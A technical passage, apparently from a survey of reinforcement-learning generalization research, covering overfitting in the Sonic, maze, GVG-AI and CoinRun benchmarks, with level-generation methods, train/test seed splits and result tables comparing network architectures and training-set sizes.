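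OpenAI announced that it would hold another round "in a few months", but apparently never did. The NeurIPS 2020 competition on generalization, which OpenAI helped to organize, used Procgen instead of Sonic.

### Too few levels and no clear measure of progress

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues, again including Hesse and Schulman, wrote that agents struggled to generalize from the Sonic benchmark's few training levels and that progress on it was hard to measure.

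They do not explain the second problem further, but the scores suggest some reasons. With only 11 test levels, a single level can change the result considerably. Jointly trained PPO led ordinary Rainbow by 379 points, but would have led by 174 without Green Hill Zone. A low score could also mean that the agent had overfit, that it learned the new level slowly, or that the level was too hard for any existing algorithm.

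Recent results from another platform game support the first point. *Stack more levels* (2026) trained PPO agents on different numbers of Mario levels, for the same total number of timesteps, and tested them on 1,000 unseen levels. An agent that learned to run for the exit finished 9 percent of the unseen levels after training on 100 levels, 46 percent after 1,000 and 63 percent after 10,000. With 50,000 levels, its success rate rose only to 65 percent, and the success rate of an agent that learned to fight enemies fell from 82 to 68 percent. The exact numbers don't carry over to Sonic, but even the smallest of these training sets was twice as large as the one in the Sonic benchmark.

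OpenAI could not easily have made its set of Sonic levels much larger. It had already used nearly all the suitable levels from three games, and designers had to build 11 more by hand for the contest's final. For CoinRun, OpenAI's researchers wrote a program to make the levels.

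## Generated mazes and arcade games: overfitting measured in 2018

Researchers elsewhere had trained agents on generated levels and tested them on different ones before OpenAI did. In April 2018, the month OpenAI released the Sonic benchmark, four Google researchers published a study of agents in generated mazes. In June, a group centred on New York University and the IT University of Copenhagen followed with a study of four arcade games.

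### Mazes with a known best score

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues wrote their own maze game for *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) because they wanted more control over the levels than Atari allows. Each maze contains two diamonds worth 1 point each, two dangerous objects worth −1 point each, and a key that is worth 0.1 points and ends the episode. An agent loses 1 point if it has not taken the key after 200 timesteps, and 0.01 points each time it tries to walk into a wall. The highest possible return is therefore 2.1, which an agent gets by collecting both diamonds and then the key.

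The generator makes three kinds of maze: an empty room of 9 by 9 squares, a 13-by-13 room with eight small obstacles, and a 13-by-13 room with walls that form tunnels. It guarantees a route to everything worth collecting. The level seed determines the whole maze, so the researchers could train on one set of seeds and test on a separate set.

They used A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of the agent play at once and update a shared network. They added a copy that played only test levels and never contributed to the updates, so they could follow the test score throughout training. For each setting they ran 20 training jobs and reported the ones with the best training scores.

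In the main experiment, agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. A second experiment tested how much an agent could memorize. In each training maze, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with a set probability, and they rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1. The level seed determined the flips, so an object kept its value whenever the same maze came up again. At a probability of 50 percent, a diamond was as likely to subtract a point as to add one, so an agent could score well in training only by memorizing the mazes. What it memorized was useless in the test mazes, where the rewards were normal.

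The table gives average returns in the empty room for the three best agents in each setting.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups had perfect training scores, but their test scores ranged from perfect to lower than an agent would get by only fetching the key. Test scores were lower in the more complicated mazes. A few agents with small training sets got worse at new mazes as training went on.

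The tests with random rewards showed that agents can memorize many mazes, even though networks in reinforcement learning are usually smaller than those in supervised learning and an agent sees a huge number of different screens. The agents learned the arbitrary values of the objects in 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. At 10,000 mazes their networks began to run out of capacity, and larger networks raised the training return from 1.2 to 1.6.

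The type of network also affected scores on new mazes. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. With 1,000 normal mazes, both types scored 2.1 in training, but on new mazes the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, which suits a game where a diamond has the same value wherever it lies.

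### Why sticky actions and random starts missed the overfitting

Zhang and colleagues then tested the methods that Atari researchers were using to discourage memorization. One was sticky actions, which sometimes make the game repeat an earlier action. Another was random starts, which here meant placing the agent on a random square of the maze.

Neither random starts nor sticky actions did much to prevent overfitting. In the empty room, training with random starts raised test scores a little, but the agents still learned the random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions, alone or combined with random starts, gave similar results. The combination did make it harder for agents to memorize large numbers of mazes with obstacles, but not mazes with tunnels.

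Sticky actions and random starts also did not reliably expose agents that had already overfit. The researchers took agents trained without any added randomness and retested them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the empty room, agents that failed on new mazes kept high scores under all three conditions. The researchers also varied the stickiness from 0 to 1. The score curves were almost identical for agents trained on 10 mazes and on 10,000, although the first group did very poorly in new mazes and the second was nearly perfect.

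Recordings of individual agents suggest why. One agent was trained on only 10 tunnel mazes. When a sticky action pushed it one square off its route in a training maze, it returned to the route and continued, probably because it had passed through the neighbouring squares during training. Zhang and colleagues describe what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, which tolerates small errors. When they started the same agent in a distant part of the same maze, it spent all 200 timesteps stuck in a corner.

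Random starts therefore revealed this agent's overfitting, but they did not reveal it in another agent that had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. That agent had learned to find its way from any square, but it was still badly overfit because it relied on memorized values for the objects.

These results are compatible with the Brute's failure under sticky actions, because a neural network, unlike the Brute, uses the screen as input and can often recover from a delayed action. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep test levels separate from training levels even when a game contains randomness, and they welcomed OpenAI's Gym Retro for supporting this separation.

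### Four arcade games with a difficulty setting

A maze of 13 by 13 squares with five objects is a very simple game. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) used more complex games from the General Video Game AI framework (GVG-AI), a collection of more than 160 games. A short description in a special language defines each game's objects and rules. Each level is a grid of text characters that stand for objects, so new levels are easy to produce.

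The researchers chose four games and wrote a level generator for each:

- In Zelda, the player takes a key to a door while avoiding or killing enemies. The generator builds a maze, removes some of its walls, and places the key, door and enemies far from the player.
- In Solarfox, a ship that never stops moving collects gems under fire. The generator places gems in part of the level and copies the pattern to the rest.
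- In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach the top of the screen. The generator makes each row a road, water or forest, then adds cars and floating logs.
- In Boulderdash, the player digs for at least ten gems among falling boulders and enemies. The generator makes a cave and scatters the objects at random.

A difficulty setting from 0 to 1 controls the number of dangers or collectable objects and the complexity of the layout. In Frogs and Boulderdash, it also controls the size of the level. The agents learned with A2C, a variant of A3C, and played a new level in every episode.

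Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. Others trained with Progressive PCG (procedural content generation), which starts at difficulty 0, adds 0.01 after each win and subtracts 0.01 after each loss. The difficulty rises as long as the agent wins more than half of its episodes, and it can reach 1 only after 100 more wins than losses.

For comparison, they also trained agents on one or more of the five human-designed levels that come with Zelda. Agents trained on the first level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, which was no better than pressing buttons at random. Agents trained on four of the levels scored about 7 to 8 on those and 1.91 on the fifth.

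The next table shows how the agents trained on generated levels performed. The generated test levels have a difficulty of 1, and the figures for human-designed levels are averages over the five levels of each game. Training lasted 100 million timesteps for Zelda, 60 million for Boulderdash and 40 million for the other two.

| Game and test levels | Random play | Trained at difficulty 1 | Trained with rising difficulty | Maximum |
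|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda, generated | 0.22 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 6.87 |
| Zelda, human-designed | 0.09 | 1.39 | 2.41 | 8.40 |
| Solarfox, generated | −4.55 | 32.43 | 21.40 | 51.83 |
| Solarfox, human-designed | −2.51 | 28.39 | 17.30 | 46.00 |
| Frogs, generated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Frogs, human-designed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Boulderdash, generated | 3.71 | 8.32 | 4.86 | 29.80 |
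| Boulderdash, human-designed | 2.05 | 6.97 | 1.77 | 50.00 |

In every game, at least one training method led to scores well above random play on new generated levels. Rising difficulty made the biggest difference in Frogs, where agents that trained only on the hardest levels learned nothing. The easiest Frogs levels are small, so an agent can reach the goal and discover that it brings a reward. In Boulderdash the method backfired. The agents started to lose when the difficulty reached 0.2 and never trained on anything harder, so they did badly on the test levels. The Solarfox agents also never reached the hardest levels. (The Solarfox figures are less certain, because the researchers had completed only one run at fixed difficulty.)

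When OpenAI released CoinRun, it summarized this study as showing that agents performed poorly at difficulty settings they had not met in training. The Zelda results only partly support that. After 60 million timesteps, agents trained at difficulty 1 scored 0.27 on levels of difficulty 0.5, about the same as random play. But agents trained at difficulty 0.5 scored 4.00 at difficulty 1, more than the 3.56 scored by agents trained at that difficulty.

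### Why the choice of generator mattered

Human-designed levels were a harder test than new levels from the same generator, though not in every game. In Zelda, agents trained with rising difficulty earned 66 percent of the maximum score on generated levels and 29 percent on human-designed ones. In Frogs, they won 57 percent of the time on generated levels and never won on human-designed ones. In Solarfox, agents trained at difficulty 1 earned about 62 percent of the maximum score on both kinds of level.

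To find out why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game, added the human-designed ones, and used a statistical method to place similar levels close together on a two-dimensional map. The human-designed Solarfox levels fell within the groups of generated ones. The human-designed Boulderdash levels lay far outside, probably because they have a fixed amount of open space while the generated levels look more like caves. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the row where the player starts, a layout the generator never produces.

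An agent has no reason to learn to handle situations its level generator never produces, so training on generated levels can replace overfitting to a few levels with overfitting to one style of level. But the map explains only some of the results. The generated and human-designed Zelda levels formed a single group on it, yet scores fell sharply from the generated levels to the human-designed ones, and the researchers could not fully explain the complete failure in Frogs. The map's two dimensions may be too few to show the differences that matter to a player.

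In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the generator more cleanly. They trained simulated robots to navigate on maps from four generators and tested each on 1,000 maps of every type. Robots trained on open spaces with scattered obstacles reached their goal on 99.5 percent of such maps but only 3.3 percent of mazes. Robots trained on mazes reached it on 84.6 percent of the open maps. Robots trained on all four types had an average success rate of 91.5 percent. They succeeded on 76.7 percent of mazes, slightly better than the 75.1 percent for robots trained only on mazes.

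The way an agent sees a level also affects how well it plays new ones. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained A2C agents on the five human-designed Zelda levels and tested them on 45 new human-designed levels. The agents won 76.7 percent of the time in training and 0.4 percent on the new levels. With the same training levels, agents that saw only the area around their character, rotated so that the character always faced up, won more often on the new levels, though still only 22 percent of the time.

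### Physical control tasks

Two other 2018 studies looked for overfitting in tasks that mostly involve physical control instead of video games. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents on different numbers of random seeds, which set a task's starting conditions. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a target, the average return on 100 unseen seeds was −99 after training on one seed, −52 after five and −50 after 100. With five possible targets, even 100 seeds were too few. The researchers also randomized rewards, as in the maze study, and found that agents could memorize them for one seed but not for 100. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues changed physical properties in six classic tasks, such as the length of a pole that the agent balances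 on a cart. PPO succeeded in 78 percent of episodes when these properties never changed, 71 percent when training and test values came from the same range, and 48 percent on a combined measure of tests with values unlike those in training. They also tried two methods designed to improve generalization. One, which concentrates training on an agent's worst episodes, raised PPO's three results to 85, 85 and 59 percent but almost completely failed with A2C. The other, which lets an agent adapt to a task as it plays, did worse than plain A2C whether combined with PPO or A2C.

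### Few games and few remedies

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues call the trends in such studies intriguing but find it hard to draw general conclusions "from so few environments". They apply this criticism to CoinRun too. The maze study covered three variants of one game. The arcade study covered four games, but the researchers lacked the computing power to try every training method on more than one of them. OpenAI's announcement of the sixteen games, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), says this line of work inspired two of them.

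There had also been little work comparing ways to reduce overfitting. Zhang, Farebrother, Packer and their colleagues had each tested two remedies, but on different tasks and with different learning algorithms, so nobody could tell from their results which remedy worked best. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the CoinRun paper that they had related overfitting to the number of training levels, as the maze study had, and had also compared several ways to reduce it.

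## CoinRun: the game, its level generator and its test levels

OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018, eight months after the Sonic benchmark. Karl Cobbe, Oleg Klimov, Christopher Hesse, Taehoon Kim and John Schulman wrote the accompanying paper. OpenAI described CoinRun in its announcement as simpler than platform games like Sonic but still a worthy test of generalization for the best algorithms of the time.

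The researchers wanted existing algorithms to be able to master CoinRun. In Sonic, a low score could just mean that the level was too hard. In CoinRun, an agent that trained on an unlimited supply of levels finished 98 percent of them, so if an agent trained on 100 levels does much worse on new ones, the likely reason is that it trained on too few.

OpenAI's other stated reason for building CoinRun was that Sonic had too few levels. CoinRun's generator can produce as many levels as researchers want, and they know exactly how many each agent has trained on.

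Results from a simple game may not hold for harder ones. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they believed the lessons would apply in more complex settings, but they could not show that with CoinRun alone.

### The rules

The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles, and touching any of them kills the character immediately. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps.

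The only reward in CoinRun is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin, with no partial credit for progress and no penalty for dying. An agent's return can therefore take only two values, and OpenAI reports results as the percentage of levels finished.

This reward can't mislead an agent the way Sonic's reward for distance could, but an untrained agent learns nothing from the reward until it reaches a coin by chance. Short, easy levels make this more likely.

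A perfect player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish a level, depending on its difficulty. The researchers therefore chose a discount factor of 0.999, so that a coin 500 timesteps away still counts for 61 percent of its reward. The time limit is twice what a perfect player needs for the longest levels, so an agent that runs out of time has most likely got stuck.

CoinRun requires little memory, and it requires little exploration because the coin is always to the right. OpenAI built two companion games, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes, in which an agent has to search and remember where it has been.

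### The picture and the painted velocity

At each timestep the agent receives a colour image centred on the character. The image is 64 by 64 pixels, which is small enough for fast training.

A single picture does not show how fast anything is moving. A character above a pit looks much the same whether it is rising or falling, but the best action may differ. OpenAI's researchers considered giving the agent several consecutive pictures at once, giving it a network with memory, or painting the character's velocity into the picture. They chose the last, painting two small squares in the upper left corner, one for horizontal and one for vertical velocity.

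Agents learned fastest with the painted squares. Agents given consecutive pictures or a memory instead overfitted in similar ways but did worse on new levels. The squares give the agent a measurement it would otherwise have to work out for itself, a task that has little to do with the layout of levels. CoinRun scores are therefore comparable only between agents that receive the same information.

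The squares that CoinRun adds to the picture show only how the character is moving at that moment. They are a much poorer guide to its place in a memorized level than the scoreboard in Sonic. Song and colleagues found that their Sonic agents could play their training levels from the scoreboard alone.

### From a seed to a level

The generator builds a level as follows:

1. It receives a level seed, one of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible numbers.
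2. It draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each with the same probability.
3. It chooses the number of sections in the level, and the length and height of each section. The difficulty influences all of these choices.
4. It adds obstacles, whose frequency also depends on the difficulty.

The same seed always gives the same level, so a researcher can store a training set as a list of seed numbers, and anyone with the list and the program can recreate the levels.

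Because the generator draws each level's difficulty first, about a third of a large training set consists of the easiest levels. The researchers describe the mix as a natural curriculum, in which an agent can find its first coins in easy levels and use what it learns there in harder ones. By contrast, the Frogs agents that Justesen and colleagues trained only on the hardest levels never learned to win.

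Justesen and colleagues had raised the difficulty as their agents improved. OpenAI's researchers mention that adjusting the mix of difficulties to an agent's skill could make training more efficient, but they kept it fixed for simplicity. A fixed mix also suits a benchmark, because all agents train on the same distribution of levels however quickly they learn, and a tester can draw new levels from that distribution.

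A level's seed doesn't indicate what the level is like. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, make this complaint about the later Procgen games. A researcher who wants a long level with few obstacles can't work out which seed to use, and has to generate levels until one turns up.

### How OpenAI divided the levels

For its main experiment, OpenAI trained nine agents. Eight had fixed training sets, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels. At the start of each episode, the program picked a level uniformly at random from the agent's set. The ninth agent had no fixed set and received a level with a new random seed each episode.

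All nine agents trained for 256M timesteps. An episode lasts about 100 timesteps on average, and OpenAI estimated that the ninth agent saw roughly 2 million levels. The other agents must have played about as many episodes, so an agent with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times. In its announcement, OpenAI put the repetitions at "thousands to millions", which is too high by its own figures. But even 125 attempts give an agent many chances to memorize parts of a level.

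Picking a random level for each episode also prevents the simplest kind of memorization. A script like JERK, which did well on Sonic by replaying button presses, could not identify which of its 100 or 16,000 levels it was in. But a neural network can recognize a level from the picture, so CoinRun agents can still memorize levels.

After training, the researchers tested each agent zero-shot for 10,000 episodes on newly drawn levels, without the practice that the Sonic benchmark allowed. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets each time, so that one unusually helpful set of 100 levels could not skew the results.

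To compare networks and methods of reducing overfitting, OpenAI instead used the same 500 levels in all training runs, and invited other researchers to train on them too. Differences between results then can't come from differences in the training levels. But a method might happen to suit those 500 levels in particular, and nobody would notice unless they also tried another set.

The code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published with the paper lets researchers do this. These are the settings that control the split:

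| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--num-levels 500` | Trains an agent on the 500 levels from the paper; other numbers give fixed sets of other sizes |
| `--set-seed 13` | Replaces the training set with a different one of the same size |
| `--train-eval` | Tests a finished agent on levels from its own training set |
| `--test-eval` | Tests a finished agent on new levels of high difficulty |
| `--test` | Uses half of the parallel processes for training and the other half for testing |

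With the last setting, a researcher can track the test score during training, as Zhang and colleagues did in their mazes, and see whether it starts to fall while the training score is still rising.

Later researchers have adapted the design to their own budgets. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), a study of whether a network's weights reveal how well it will generalize, trained 3,000 agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun. Each agent trained on 20 levels for only 150,000 timesteps and was tested on 500 unseen levels. A success rate measured on 500 levels has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is acceptable for finding a pattern across thousands of agents but too coarse for separating two methods that differ by a point or two.

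### Could a test level be a training level?

The program does not check whether a new test level is also in the training set. Cobbe and colleagues say so in the instructions for the code and call the probability of a collision negligible. If training and test seeds both come at random from the same range of 2^32 numbers, the expected overlap is easy to calculate:

expected repeats = test episodes × training levels ÷ 2^32

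With 500 training levels, the expected number of episodes on a training level in a 10,000-episode test is about 0.001, or one in about 860 runs of the whole test. With 16,000 training levels, the expected number is 0.04.

The chance that a test level repeats a training level is larger for the agent with the unlimited supply of levels. After 2 million training levels, about 5 of the 10,000 test episodes should take place on a level the agent has already played. OpenAI's statement that this agent meets no test level before the test is therefore probably not quite true. But 5 episodes in 10,000 can change the success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the agent has usually played each of those levels only once.

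About 470 of the ninth agent's levels should come up twice, although the announcement states that it sees each one "exactly once". Its two million seeds form about 2 trillion pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. The repeats amount to roughly one level in 4,000, too few to matter for training.

Users of the Procgen games usually give training and test levels separate ranges of seeds, so that no test seed is also a training seed. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trained agents on the 200 levels with seeds 0 to 199 and tested them on levels with seeds from 200 upward.

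*Leveraging weights signals* says that different CoinRun seeds always produce different levels, but OpenAI's paper says only that the same seed always produces the same level. *Jasmine* (2025), which introduces software for training models to predict video, provides a partial check. Its developers recorded 50 million frames of random play in CoinRun, using a new seed for every episode. They found no duplicate episodes, though 7.46 percent of the frames were duplicates.

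The absence of duplicate episodes is weak evidence that the levels all differed, because two episodes of random play on the same level would also look different. The duplicate frames are not alarming, since some probably come from moments when the character stood still and others may show similar stretches of different levels. An agent in a new CoinRun level should see some familiar images, because the benchmark tests whether it can apply what it has learned about pits and monsters to a new arrangement of them.

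### Hard test levels and mixed test levels

In the first version of the CoinRun paper, the training sets contained levels of all three difficulties, but the test set contained only high-difficulty levels because the researchers wanted to separate good agents from poor ones more clearly. For the final version in 2019, they drew test levels from the same distribution as the training levels.

The change greatly affected the scores. Agents trained on 100 levels finished 99 percent of those levels, about 30 percent of the hard test levels and 67 percent of the mixed ones. The gap between training and test was 69 points for the hard levels and 32 for the mixed ones. If "high difficulty" means difficulty 3, which makes up a third of the mixed levels, these agents must have finished about 85 percent of new levels at the two lower difficulties.

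Some of the larger gap came from the difficulty of the levels rather than from overfitting. The first version of the paper includes results for agents that got a new level in every episode and so had practically no chance to overfit to particular levels. With the smaller of OpenAI's two main networks, these agents finished 91 percent of their training levels and 77 percent of the hard test levels, a gap of 14 points. With the larger network, the gap was less than 3 points.

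The hard test also separated weak agents from better ones more clearly, because agents that have learned little about jumping can still finish many easy levels. But in the final version of the paper, a difference in difficulty no longer inflates the gap between training and test scores.

OpenAI has archived the published code and does not plan to update it. The code's instructions still describe the test on hard levels, so researchers who follow them should expect much lower test scores than those in the final paper, even if their agents are just as good.

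### New levels of the same kind

Drawing training and test levels from one generator also limits what the test can measure. According to a survey by Kirk and colleagues, levels of the Procgen games vary in how the screen looks and how the level is arranged at the start. The physics and the reward stay the same, so a high score on new CoinRun levels is no evidence that an agent could cope with a heavier character or a different goal.

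The test also cannot show whether an agent has understood the goal. The coin is at the far right of every training and test level, so an agent that simply runs to the end will also get the coin. Running to the end and seeking the coin lead to different behavior only if someone moves the coin. Recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show an agent that still runs to the end of the level after the coin has been moved.

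With a generator that accepts only a seed, researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on but not which kinds. According to Kirk and colleagues, this leaves three possible experiments: training on a single level, on a small set, or on practically everything the generator can produce. They found no examples of single-level training in games of this type, probably because it is difficult. OpenAI's eight agents with fixed sets are examples of the second experiment, and its ninth agent is an example of the third.

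Kirk and colleagues think reinforcement learning researchers should replace testing on the training environment with a new standard, which is to train on the full range of levels and test on held-out seeds. They add that this method is only a weak test of generalization, because it rules out little besides memorization. Training on a small set of levels makes the test stricter, since an agent can do well on those levels and still fail on others.

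Researchers need access to the generator's internal settings to answer more specific questions. For example, they might want to train agents on levels with few sections and test them on levels with many, or test agents on a combination of obstacles that never occurred in training. With only seeds, they would first have to label thousands of generated levels or work directly with the generator's code.

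Tan, Wang and Wang modified the Procgen games, including CoinRun, so that users can change more than 200 settings, such as the number of sections in a level, the character's speed and the maximum length of an episode. Each timestep takes about 10 percent longer to compute than in the original. They acknowledge that having so many settings makes results harder to compare between studies, and they did not propose a standard test.

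## CoinRun: how many training levels an agent needs

Agents that trained on 500 CoinRun levels finished nearly all of those levels but only 71 or 80 percent of new ones, depending on their neural network. The gap shrank as OpenAI's researchers added training levels, but closing it took thousands of them, far more than the 47 in the Sonic benchmark.

These results come from the experiment with nine training sets, in which each agent trained for 256M timesteps. Each agent played 256 copies of the game at once, and PPO updated its network after every 256 timesteps in each copy, so training consisted of about 3,900 rounds of play and learning.

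### Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN

The researchers ran the experiment with two convolutional networks. They called the smaller one Nature-CNN because DeepMind had used it for the 2015 version of DQN, which appeared in the journal *Nature*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists its layers:

1. The first layer has 32 filters. Each covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels and moves across the picture 4 pixels at a time.
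2. The second has 64 filters that cover 4 by 4 points of the first layer's output and move 2 points at a time.
3. The third has 64 filters that cover 3 by 3 points and move 1 point at a time.
4. A fully connected layer of 512 units combines the results.

A final layer turns these 512 numbers into the output. For DQN, the output is a value for each action. For PPO, it is a probability for each action and an estimate of the return.

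The larger network comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which used it in a method for training one agent on many tasks across many machines. OpenAI borrowed the network but not the learning method. *Impoola* (2025) describes the network as three sequences of layers, with 16, 32 and 32 filters per layer. Each sequence has a convolutional layer, then a pooling step that shrinks the picture by keeping only the largest value in each small area, then two residual blocks. A residual block passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the original input. The block can therefore leave its input almost unchanged when changing it wouldn't help, which makes deep networks easier to train.

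Each sequence therefore has five convolutional layers, and the network has 15, compared with 3 in Nature-CNN. The additional layers increase the network's size only modestly. In the version Espeholt and colleagues used, the 15-layer network had 1.6 million parameters, while a network with only 2 convolutional layers had 1.2 million.

IMPALA-CNN is still widely used in reinforcement learning from images, according to *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), which uses an enlarged version for Atari games.

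### The results for CoinRun

The table gives the percentage of levels that agents finished. The gaps are differences between the unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the rounded scores in the table.

| Training levels | Nature: training | Nature: test | Nature: gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test | IMPALA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
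| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

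OpenAI reported that substantial overfitting occurs with fewer than 4,000 training levels and that some remains even with 16,000. The results don't show a threshold at 4,000 or any other number, and how many levels an agent needs depends heavily on its network. With 4,000 levels, Nature-CNN agents still had a 12-point gap between training and test performance, while the gap for IMPALA-CNN agents was less than 2 points. With 16,000 levels, the IMPALA-CNN gap was smaller than the variation between repetitions.

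IMPALA-CNN agents reached a test score of about 85 percent with 1,000 training levels, while Nature-CNN agents needed 8,000 to do about as well. With 2,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN agents did slightly better on new levels than Nature-CNN agents that had trained on an unlimited number.

Overfitting explains only part of the difference between the networks. Nature-CNN agents trained on unlimited levels performed almost equally well on training and test levels, but they failed on about 10 percent of each. They had not learned to play well enough in 256M timesteps, and more training levels could not have helped.

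With 100 training levels, the two networks tied in the final figures. The IMPALA-CNN agents did 0.2 points worse than the Nature-CNN agents, but results varied by 1 to 2 points between repetitions. A better network apparently can't make up for a training set this small. The IMPALA-CNN agents' advantage grew to more than 17 points at 4,000 levels, then shrank as the Nature-CNN agents caught up. OpenAI had announced that the IMPALA-CNN agents generalized "much better with any training set", and according to the paper, they did better in the test with every set. Both statements date from the first version of the experiment, which used only hard test levels, so they may have been true of that test.

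OpenAI's researchers also tried a larger network, IMPALA-Large, with five sequences instead of three and twice as many filters per layer. It did better than IMPALA-CNN with both 500 training levels and an unlimited number. Even larger networks brought diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

The researchers considered comparing networks using only an unlimited supply of training levels, where an agent's training score already measures how well it handles new levels. IMPALA-CNN agents learned much faster than Nature-CNN agents under these conditions. But the researchers preferred to test agents trained on a fixed set of levels, because a change such as a better learning rate might speed up training without improving generalization.

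### How much skill a test score represents

OpenAI's table does not include a score for an agent that ignores the screen. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 67 percent success rate for agents trained on 100 levels reflects skill. A third of the test levels have the lowest difficulty, and some of those may require little more than running right and jumping.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) shows that comparing agents with random play can change how one interprets a generalization gap. One of the several Procgen games it covers is Heist, in which the player collects keys to open locks in a maze. After 25M timesteps, agents had an average return of 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels, they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents therefore had a generalization gap of 3.94 but no measurable skill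 at new levels.

CoinRun agents clearly learned something that carried over to new levels, since their test scores rose from 67 percent to as high as 98 percent as the researchers added training levels. The baseline matters most for the smallest training sets, where a score of 67 percent may overstate how much the agents learned.

The length of training also affects the gap. In the Procgen game StarPilot, the same study found no measurable gap after 8M timesteps and a gap of 2.11 in a run of 25M, although the longer run also used more copies of the game at once. All the CoinRun figures in the table are for agents trained for 256M timesteps, and shorter or longer training might have produced different gaps with the same levels.

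### CoinRun-Platforms

OpenAI's researchers repeated the experiment with two other games because a single game could not establish how many levels agents need in general. Both games require memory, so the researchers gave IMPALA-CNN a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one timestep to the next.

In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered randomly across the platforms of a large level, and the agent sometimes has to backtrack to find them all. It has 1,000 timesteps and must avoid moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9 points. The image omits the squares that show velocity in CoinRun, since an agent with memory can work out its velocity from earlier images.

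The researchers trained these agents for 2B timesteps, eight times as long as in CoinRun, and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives average returns.

| Training levels | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
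| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

Agents trained on 100 levels earned about five sixths less return on new levels than on the ones they trained on. OpenAI's researchers estimated that overfitting ended at around 4,000 training levels. This fits the table, where the gap between training and test return was 1.5 points with 1,600 levels and, with 6,400, was smaller than the variation between runs.

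A researcher who stopped adding levels once the gap between training and test scores closed would have stopped too soon. Agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.4 on new ones, 28 percent less than agents trained on an unlimited supply.

All of these agents also needed more training. With unlimited levels, the average return kept rising until about 6 billion timesteps, then levelled off at 20, which the researchers considered close to the best possible. The table therefore partly reflects how quickly agents learn from training sets of different sizes, and the differences might shrink if all the agents trained for longer.

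### RandomMazes

RandomMazes looks much simpler. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 block of cells around it. It can move to an empty neighbouring cell, and it gets a fixed reward if it finds the goal within 500 timesteps. Agents trained for 256M timesteps, again with three repetitions, and their scores are the percentages of mazes they solved.

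| Training levels | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 93.6 | 74.1 | 19.5 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 | 15.1 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
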